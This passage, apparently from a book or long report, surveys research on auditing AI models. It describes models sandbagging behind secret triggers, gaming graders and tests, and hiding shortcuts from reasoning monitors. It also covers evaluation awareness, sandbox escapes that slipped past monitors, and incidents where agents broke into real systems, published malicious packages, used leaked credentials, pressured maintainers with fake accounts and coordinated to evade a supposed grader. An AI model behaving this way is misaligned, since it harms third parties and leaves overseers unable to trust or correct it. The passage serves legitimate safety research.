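The helper was another model that wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. With it, an auditor could identify the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The auditor rarely found this fault by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. When the audited model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as in its training data. The auditor then checked how the model treated people from different companies. With the helper, the auditor found the fault in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another.

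White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. On models with the tougher training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. A sparse autoencoder did help in one case, a model sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor found this fault once in 16 attempts by chatting and eight times with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But it found the fault 15 times by writing the first words of the model's answers, with the helper.

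Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an auditor does with it the "tool-to-agent gap". They traced it partly to the auditor not using its tools. In two thirds of the attempts where it could give the model raw text to continue, it never did. Other tools distracted the auditor. For example, models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its time on those. Sometimes the auditor had the right evidence but couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code.

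Some of this gap may be due to a weak auditor, and the researchers think it may narrow as agents improve. But people can also neglect a good tool or fail to interpret good evidence, as OpenAI did with its testers' unease before the April 2025 update. Testing a tool with the person or program that will use it therefore shows its value better than testing the tool alone.

### Models that hide what they can do

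Britain's AI Security Institute tests what new models can do, including whether they have dangerous abilities. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could pass as safe. A model might also pass as safe by accident if training meant to remove dangerous knowledge only hid it, as had often happened in the models Shone and Dunlap examined.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the institute and its partners ran to see whether testers would notice models underperforming on purpose. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed. A blue team had to identify those two without accusing the other three. The red team could give the innocent models odd but harmless habits. The blue team had 160 hours of work for the first phase and another 80 for the second, when it could also train the models.

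The two underperforming models started as Llama 3.3 70B. The red team trained them to imitate a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, unless the input contained a secret signal. This made their mistakes look natural. In one question, the model called Cedar had to count musical instruments. It gave the correct answer, 11, when the signal was present and answered 8 when the signal was absent. The small model also got the question wrong.

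| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's confidence that it was underperforming, phase one | Phase two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Made it underperform on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it underperform on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Taught it to overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Taught it to switch languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded a small model with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

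To win, the blue team had to put the probability of underperformance at 90% or more for both underperforming models and at 50% or less for the others, which probably encouraged it to exaggerate its confidence. It classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin for each model would average two and a half correct. After the first phase, it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

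Reading the models' answers misled the blue team badly. An AI program that helped with this classified Baobab's arithmetic errors as deliberate and flagged its score of 49.9% on science questions as suspiciously close to half. The team distrusted Yew because it performed poorly for its apparent size, but it was a small model made to look large. Changing the prompts didn't help either. The team tried many, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected improvements, but harmless models sometimes improved more than Cedar. The team also tried to trick the models into incriminating themselves, but none did.

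A linear probe for deception pointed to Cedar on many tasks. It also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team didn't trust the probe enough to act on it. Such distrust is hard to avoid, because a team that doesn't know the answer can't tell which of its conflicting tools is working.

Training worked best. In the second phase, the blue team trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task, then tested it on the rest. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tasks. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles, where Oak would have gained about 35 percentage points. But Baobab, which had no secret objective, also gained 10 points on science questions, so an improvement alone doesn't prove that a model was underperforming.

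A tester who only needs to know what a model can do doesn't have to settle whether training improves its score through honesty or practice. The tester can train every model on an example of the task and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now. It requires permission to train the model and a correct solution to train on. They warn that training may restore hidden abilities more easily in models with a secret signal than in models that underperform for reasons of their own. Training on a different task sometimes failed to restore the hidden ability, so the example has to match what the tester wants to measure.

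Auditors have done better against models that don't hide their objectives. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's release audit on three models that would sabotage the company but had not been trained to conceal this. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models.

### Comparing a suspect with a panel

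Comparing a suspect model with a healthy one could reveal a fault that nobody had thought to look for, though in practice auditors rarely have a nearly identical healthy model to compare. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors receive two nearly identical models and must identify which one has learned a harmful behaviour, with little or no information about that behaviour.

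Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, published in July, compare the suspect with a panel of other models instead. They train one sparse autoencoder on four models at once, which produces a shared dictionary of 65,536 features. Researchers need to interpret this dictionary, the atlas, only once. When a new model arrives, they run it and the panel on the same text and work out how well the panel's features predict the new model's activations. The part that these features can't predict is

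$$r = h - Dz$$

where $h$ is the new model's activations, $z$ is the strengths of the panel's features and $D$ translates these features into the new model's activations. If the activations for some word are (3, 2) and the panel's features predict (3, 0.5), the remainder is (0, 1.5). A second sparse autoencoder then looks for features in these remainders only. Whatever it finds is something that the panel's features don't account for.

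Wu and Che tested this on Mistral and Qwen, two open models of about seven billion parameters, leaving each out of the panel when it was the model being audited. They gave each model three secret objectives in turn: promoting an invented dessert brand, the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, and the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The planted feature ranked first in all six paired runs. On Mistral, they also tried a sparse autoencoder trained on that model alone and a method that compares two models, and neither ranked the planted feature first. Changing the activations along the new features stopped the planted behaviour without affecting similar harmless behaviour.

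Wu and Che also examined Qwen without planting anything in it. Its remainders contained features connected with emergency powers, suspending news media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Strengthening these features changed how the model framed political questions but left its answers to 100 unrelated prompts unchanged. They describe this only as a difference from four particular models on particular prompts, and a different panel might not show it.

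The remainder also contains much besides faults. The panel's features did not account for 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations and 73% of the variation in Qwen's. Some of this unexplained variation is technical, since Qwen was also the hardest model to reconstruct when it was part of the panel. A more basic limit is that an atlas would treat a fault shared by the whole panel as normal. Shared faults are likely because companies train their models on much of the same web text.

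### Faults that are too easy to find, or too hard

The atlas ranked a planted objective first, but planted faults may be unusually easy to find because of how researchers plant them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms. They gave each one and its original model 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, recorded the activations for the first five tokens and averaged the differences between the two models. Although the text was unrelated to the planted faults, the differences for a model that had learned false facts about baking translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about baking a cake.

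An AI auditor with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the information helped because the training was so narrow. If every example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by shifting all its activations slightly toward cakes, whatever the input. When the researchers removed the shift, the model got worse at predicting the training documents and better at predicting unrelated text. A fault that develops during ordinary training, among millions of examples on many subjects, would be less likely to leave such a clear trace.

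Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that repairing model organisms is harder than this result suggests. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a stronger habit would be easier to find. They then tried four white-box methods on each model.

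How easily a method found a quirk depended strongly on how the researchers had trained it into the model, and the ranking of training methods by difficulty changed from one quirk to another. Mixing in unrelated text made quirks harder to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Quirks were usually hardest to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training instead of adding them later, which is also the closest to how a real fault would arise.

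The researchers made an even harder case by training new models on the first models' answers. These copies showed the quirk about as often, but activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified it only 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in the first models. This may be because the copies learn from ordinary answers and never see the artificial documents that make the quirk easier to detect. All the models had only about a billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for large ones.

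Poor training can also make a fault too hard to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had given a secret rule for deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. These models had learned to reply with a single "yes" or "no", and some could no longer explain any decision. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with DPO, the models kept more of their general ability. The logit lens, which translates a model's activations into words, also became better at revealing the rule in the models that improved most. A method may therefore fail in an auditing game because the model is damaged.

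To limit this damage, they suggest moving the finished model part of the way back toward the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{faulty}}$$

Here $W$ stands for the model's parameters, and $q$ is 1 for the faulty model and 0 for the original. The researchers tried this on a model trained to recommend more aggressive treatment for younger patients. With $q$ at 0.8, the model showed the bias as often as it did at 1. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too rare to study. Medical accuracy recovered as $q$ fell, so a value near 0.8 gave a more realistic model with the same fault.

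Researchers now disagree on whether to mix in other text. Minder and colleagues recommend it, Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect, and Wang and colleagues advise against it because ordinary chat data changed how their medical models reasoned. Better-performing models also did not always reveal more. Among models with a racial bias, those with better medical accuracy gave clearer signs of it, but among models with a gender bias, those that were better at chat gave fewer signs. These are correlations, and it is still unclear which features of a model organism matter.

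Success rates from auditing games therefore don't estimate how often an audit would catch a real fault. They are more useful for comparing methods, if the comparison covers models made in several ways. AuditBench does this better than the 2025 game, although all its models come from narrow training.

### Explaining faults that nobody planted

Researchers plant faults so that they have a known right answer to check an explanation against. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) describes another way to check one. If an explanation is right about what caused a model's behaviour, it should predict what happens when someone changes that cause. The experimenter can test this without planting anything, by editing the prompt and running the model again.

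The program CHIVE gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 answers to each. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour, suggests causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain a line of code that multiplies a random fraction by 10, rounds down and adds 2. The result can be anything from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 answers the model put the range at 2 to 9. The code's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the misleading names had caused it.

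The researchers used these experiments to test white-box tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. It worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. All three had helped in auditing games, but none improved its predictions here. The tools also didn't help predictors from OpenAI and Google, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to find better ways to use them.

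Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether the evidence is already visible in the conversation. In a model with a planted fault, a tool may report a concept that does not belong in the conversation, such as a secret word, and the auditor can follow it up. In the Gemma example, a tool might report the names "max" and "min" and the idea of a range, but anyone can already see these in the conversation, and the auditor needs to know that the names caused the mistake. The researchers checked the natural language autoencoder's descriptions in cases where an edit did change the behaviour, and only 0.6% of them stated such a link.

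Supporters of these tools often argue that they are meant to suggest explanations, which people can then test in other ways. The researchers looked at four published cases where a natural language autoencoder had suggested an explanation. In each, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases is a small sample, and a cause may be easier to guess once somebody has decided the behaviour is worth describing.

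The test also excluded the kind of evidence that had worked best in earlier research. Tools could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result Claude had to predict. This rule would have excluded Anthropic's experiment on the Dallas question, which replaced Texas with California inside the model. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations to explain everyday behaviour, but much weaker evidence against white-box methods in general.

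CHIVE's edits may prove more useful to auditors than the tools it tested. Each edit changes one thing and shows what follows, like the forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' market. An investigation costs $1 to $2 and doesn't require a named fault, since the investigator looks for anything unexpected. In one case, the investigator traced a model's willingness to help an employee secretly avoid a safety review to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". But the method works only if the behaviour appears in the sampled answers and an edit can isolate its cause. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test but doesn't write this down, there may be no edit to the prompt that would reveal it.

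## What Claude thinks but does not write

A model that suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so can pass without showing how it would behave elsewhere. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for such suspicions in the model's activations using a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models that turns activations into sentences and back. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's introduction for general readers, says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". The phrase is convenient shorthand, since researchers can only study what information the activations contain. When they write that a model "believes" something, they are inferring it from that information.

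### From activations to a paragraph and back

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a list of features, which someone then has to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with a few short paragraphs of English. The method starts with two copies of the model under study.

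The researchers run a text through the original model and record the activations $h$ at one layer for one token. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives these numbers in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to work out the original numbers. If its answer is $\hat h$, the verbalizer's reward is

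$$r = -\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

Suppose a model has only two activations, (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor turns one description into (0.5, 0.9), an error of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and another into (0.8, 0.6), an error of 0.08. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first one. At the same time, ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor so that its next output from the same description is closer to (0.6, 0.8).

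The researchers score the pair by comparing its average error with the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing gives an error of 0.10 and the pair gives 0.03, the score is 1 − 0.03/0.10, or 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given activations in place of a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what information a language model would be tracking at the end of each one. Before reinforcement learning, they trained both copies on these guesses, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from this starting point, to keep its writing readable.

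### Why a good score doesn't make a description true

The reward depends only on how closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals. If both copies started using "banana" to mean that a user seems depressed, the numbers could match perfectly, but a reader would learn nothing from the description. Something like this happened in early experiments that skipped the first round of training, where some verbalizers gradually began producing garbled text while their scores rose.

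A verbalizer can also make things up. It is a complete language model, so it can guess what sort of text the activations came from and add details that usually appear in such text. Training penalizes an invented detail only slightly if the reconstructor has learned to ignore it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for a private code by shuffling their points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on the ordinary meaning. Invented details were a bigger problem. For example, one description of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several tokens. More training did not make false claims rarer.

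These checks cover claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. To test claims about what the model was doing with the text, the researchers changed its activations and observed the result. They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of Claude's activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude changed its rhyme to "mouse" or "house", as intended.

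That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activations to match, Claude gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence, because the edit didn't include the answer. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

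### What the audit found

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it switched to Russian after a user in distress mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's descriptions had referred to Russian well before the mention of vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the training data. This is the audit's most convincing result because it led to a fault that people could confirm without relying on the autoencoder.

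Another case looked like dishonesty. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

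They also gave the autoencoder to an AI auditor investigating the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed flaws in its grader. With the autoencoder and ordinary chat, the auditor could find the secret objective without the training data, which had been crucial in earlier audits. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not help. But an auditor that could search only the early training data found documents revealing the objective almost at once and gained nothing from the autoencoder. The results also depended on the layer. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the objective behind them.

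### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test is whether the model will blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

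To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses. They counted a conversation as test-aware if any description treated the situation as a test. The share of test-aware conversations was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote about being tested. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* puts the share at 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% in real Claude.ai conversations. Some descriptions mentioned SWE-bench by name. A model may recognise a famous benchmark because its questions appear all over the web, which is less worrying than suspecting a safety test.

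Nobody can check these results against what the model actually believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they strengthened activations linked to testing and fell when they weakened them. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. A formal chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

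The percentages mean little on their own because they depend heavily on how many tokens were sampled. If each description has a chance $q$ of mentioning a test, the chance that at least one of 50 does is $1-(1-q)^{50}$, so a $q$ of only 0.6% is enough to produce 26%. This is only a rough guide, because descriptions from the same conversation aren't independent. Sampling can also miss signs of awareness. On the blackmail test, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own writing, apparently because few of the 50 tokens were near the sentences where the model mentioned a test.

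Later Claude models recognise tests more often. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic used a program with white-box tools to review the conversations from its own automated audit. In 43% of them, the program linked a specific choice by Mythos 5.2 to awareness of a test, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

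Knowing that awareness affected a choice doesn't show whether it made the model behave better or worse. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted Fable 5.2, the general release of the same model, to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the researcher added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single task, and the researcher calls it very tentative.

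### Asking the activations a question

An activation oracle also turns activations into language, but it answers a question instead of describing whatever it finds. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million examples with known answers to train language models to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Some questions were about the other model's standing instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required the words just before or after the point where the researchers recorded the activations.

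The oracles then had to answer questions unlike those in their training. One set of models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models with secret instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Across three such tests, it beat every earlier white-box method, but a black-box method did better on one.

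An oracle is the more practical tool for an auditor who knows what to ask. Training one for a model with 70 billion parameters took 90 hours on a single high-end chip. Reinforcement learning for a natural language autoencoder on a model with 27 billion parameters took 36 hours on 16 such chips, or 576 chip-hours. The autoencoder is also slow to use, because it writes up to 500 tokens about every token it examines.

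But a question can suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because the question makes that seem plausible. Nobody at Anthropic would have had a reason to ask this before reading the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about ten points. One oracle confidently invented a story about brand names to explain an answer about electronic locks. The researchers had trained these oracles on one narrow set of questions, so better-trained ones may be more reliable.

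### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Reading activations would matter less if models always wrote down what they were doing. Most monitoring assumes that they write down enough. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, defines monitorability as how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. By this standard, a chain of thought can leave out some of the model's computation as long as it contains enough for a monitor, usually another language model, to catch misbehaviour. The researchers found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor, and the leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

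Training can easily make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it thinks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning too. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and if it only stops writing about them, it still gets the reward they bring. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while unmentioned ones rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write while reasoning.

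Avoiding such mistakes may not be enough, because greater ability also makes reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI had already found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make monitoring harder: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controlling what the reasoning text contains. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at solving problems without written steps, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning text. The researchers call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

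AISI's December 2026 study, reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), tested how well models solve problems without writing any steps and how well they leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the study managed only problems that would take about six. When a task is too hard for a model to solve without writing, it has to write something a monitor can read, and far fewer tasks are now that hard. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers had told them to leave it out, and the study gives no figures on how often models do this in real use.

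AISI also tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions while the model tried to escape a simulated sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Even with its safeguards switched off, that version refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of its runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

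### Claude's break-ins and the excuse of a simulation

In July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was a quickly written first account. The test instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In their reasoning, the models often described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour.

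Anthropic withdrew that reading in September. In a longer assessment, it wrote that it had been too confident in treating Claude's written reasoning as proof of what the model believed. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident but no others as serious.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that check new packages. The model then used one company's leaked credentials to enter that company's live database. In its reasoning, the model kept referring to a simulation.

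Anthropic's researchers first tested whether the model could have recognized that the system was real. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in the rest.

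Next, they edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it admitted the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of runs. Reminding the model to stay within the scope of its task also worked, but the effect wore off quickly.

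| Steps the model had taken since the reminder | Runs in which it stopped |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic then looked at the activations. At 234 points in the transcript, the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning. At 44 of these, or 19%, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. In one case, the reasoning mentioned a simulated payment page while the description referred to a real one. Anthropic also used a second tool, the template lens, which measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. This showed traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

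Anthropic says the results only weakly suggest a mismatch between what Mythos 5 believed and what it wrote. The payment page was real, so a description that calls it real may reflect what was on the page rather than a hidden belief. The autoencoder also labeled some of the model's later answers as "building a justification for continuing", but those answers did argue for continuing, so the phrase may just describe the text.

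The inside evidence therefore added little. It agreed with the edited transcripts and the questions, but neither of the two faults that Anthropic identified, biased reasoning and recklessness, depends on it. The company still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both have weaknesses, though. For example, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers told it that its operators would not read the reply.

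Anthropic ran several of its newer safeguards on the old transcripts. Its monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. Reading the chain of thought made that monitor worse in this case, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify the incident as harmless.

AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests of Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately allowed internet access. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly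 and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model again gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prone to this behaviour.

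### What oversight depends on

In May 2026, before any of these incidents became public, AISI examined what oversight of AI depends on. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on a review of the research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the result. People can monitor a model's activations, its chain of thought, its actions, and its messages to other agents. Existing methods largely work on today's models because these mostly reason in text, have limited ability to game tests, and represent things in ways that people can partly interpret. None of these conditions is guaranteed to last. The review found more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken, and found newer methods too immature to make up for the loss.

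The experts disagreed about whether future models will still reason in text. Some designs would let a model reason entirely in its internal state, which would remove one of the best sources of evidence. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies that explore such designs to share evidence on how those designs affect monitoring. A company that gives up readable reasoning might gain an advantage over its rivals, so here too competition could produce a result that few of them want.

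They also disagreed about whether watching and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm. Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic's real-time monitors did well on the break-ins, but AISI's action monitor missed many escapes from the weakest sandbox. Action monitoring probably needs a well-built sandbox, so that a model has to do something complicated and conspicuous to get out.

A third dispute was about honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. If Fable 5.2 behaves better whenever it recognises a test, good behaviour in a honeypot is weak evidence of safety, and bad behaviour is more informative. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated, since Mythos 5 also wrote that its situation was simulated while it was attacking real targets.

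Finally, the experts disagreed about whether developers can train models to support oversight, for example by being honest or reasoning more openly, in a way that carries over to real use. Google's accident shows that training can change what a model discloses for the worse, but it is little evidence of whether deliberate training for openness would work.

Writing on LessWrong, Jordan Taylor, who worked on the review, gave a personal verdict of "pretty decent oversight. Not great, not terrible". The review had warned that some loss could go unnoticed because many properties that oversight relies on are not routinely tracked. AISI has since tracked several of them in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

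## The 1,200 AI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents separate computer-security tasks. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to message each other, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. The agents left records of most of what they did and why, but the records were far too long for people to read.

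OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine these records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. The three published their findings in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

The tasks came from ExploitGym, a test that gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't let anyone reach the flag. They included these tasks unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable.

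OpenAI wanted to measure the full hacking ability of its models, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained this model for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release it. The other agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Some agents had enough computing power to run for days.

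OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox. But they all installed software from the same internal repository, where they could see traces of each other's activity. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note there asking for ideas. Others found the note and began posting their own. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and could have submitted them for full marks. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, to check how they had found the flags. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, yet hundreds of agents acted on this belief for days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*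 (2026), their efforts to get around the supposed check did nothing for their scores. Højmark and colleagues had found that o3's behaviour also depended on what it believed its grader rewarded.

### How the agents divided the work

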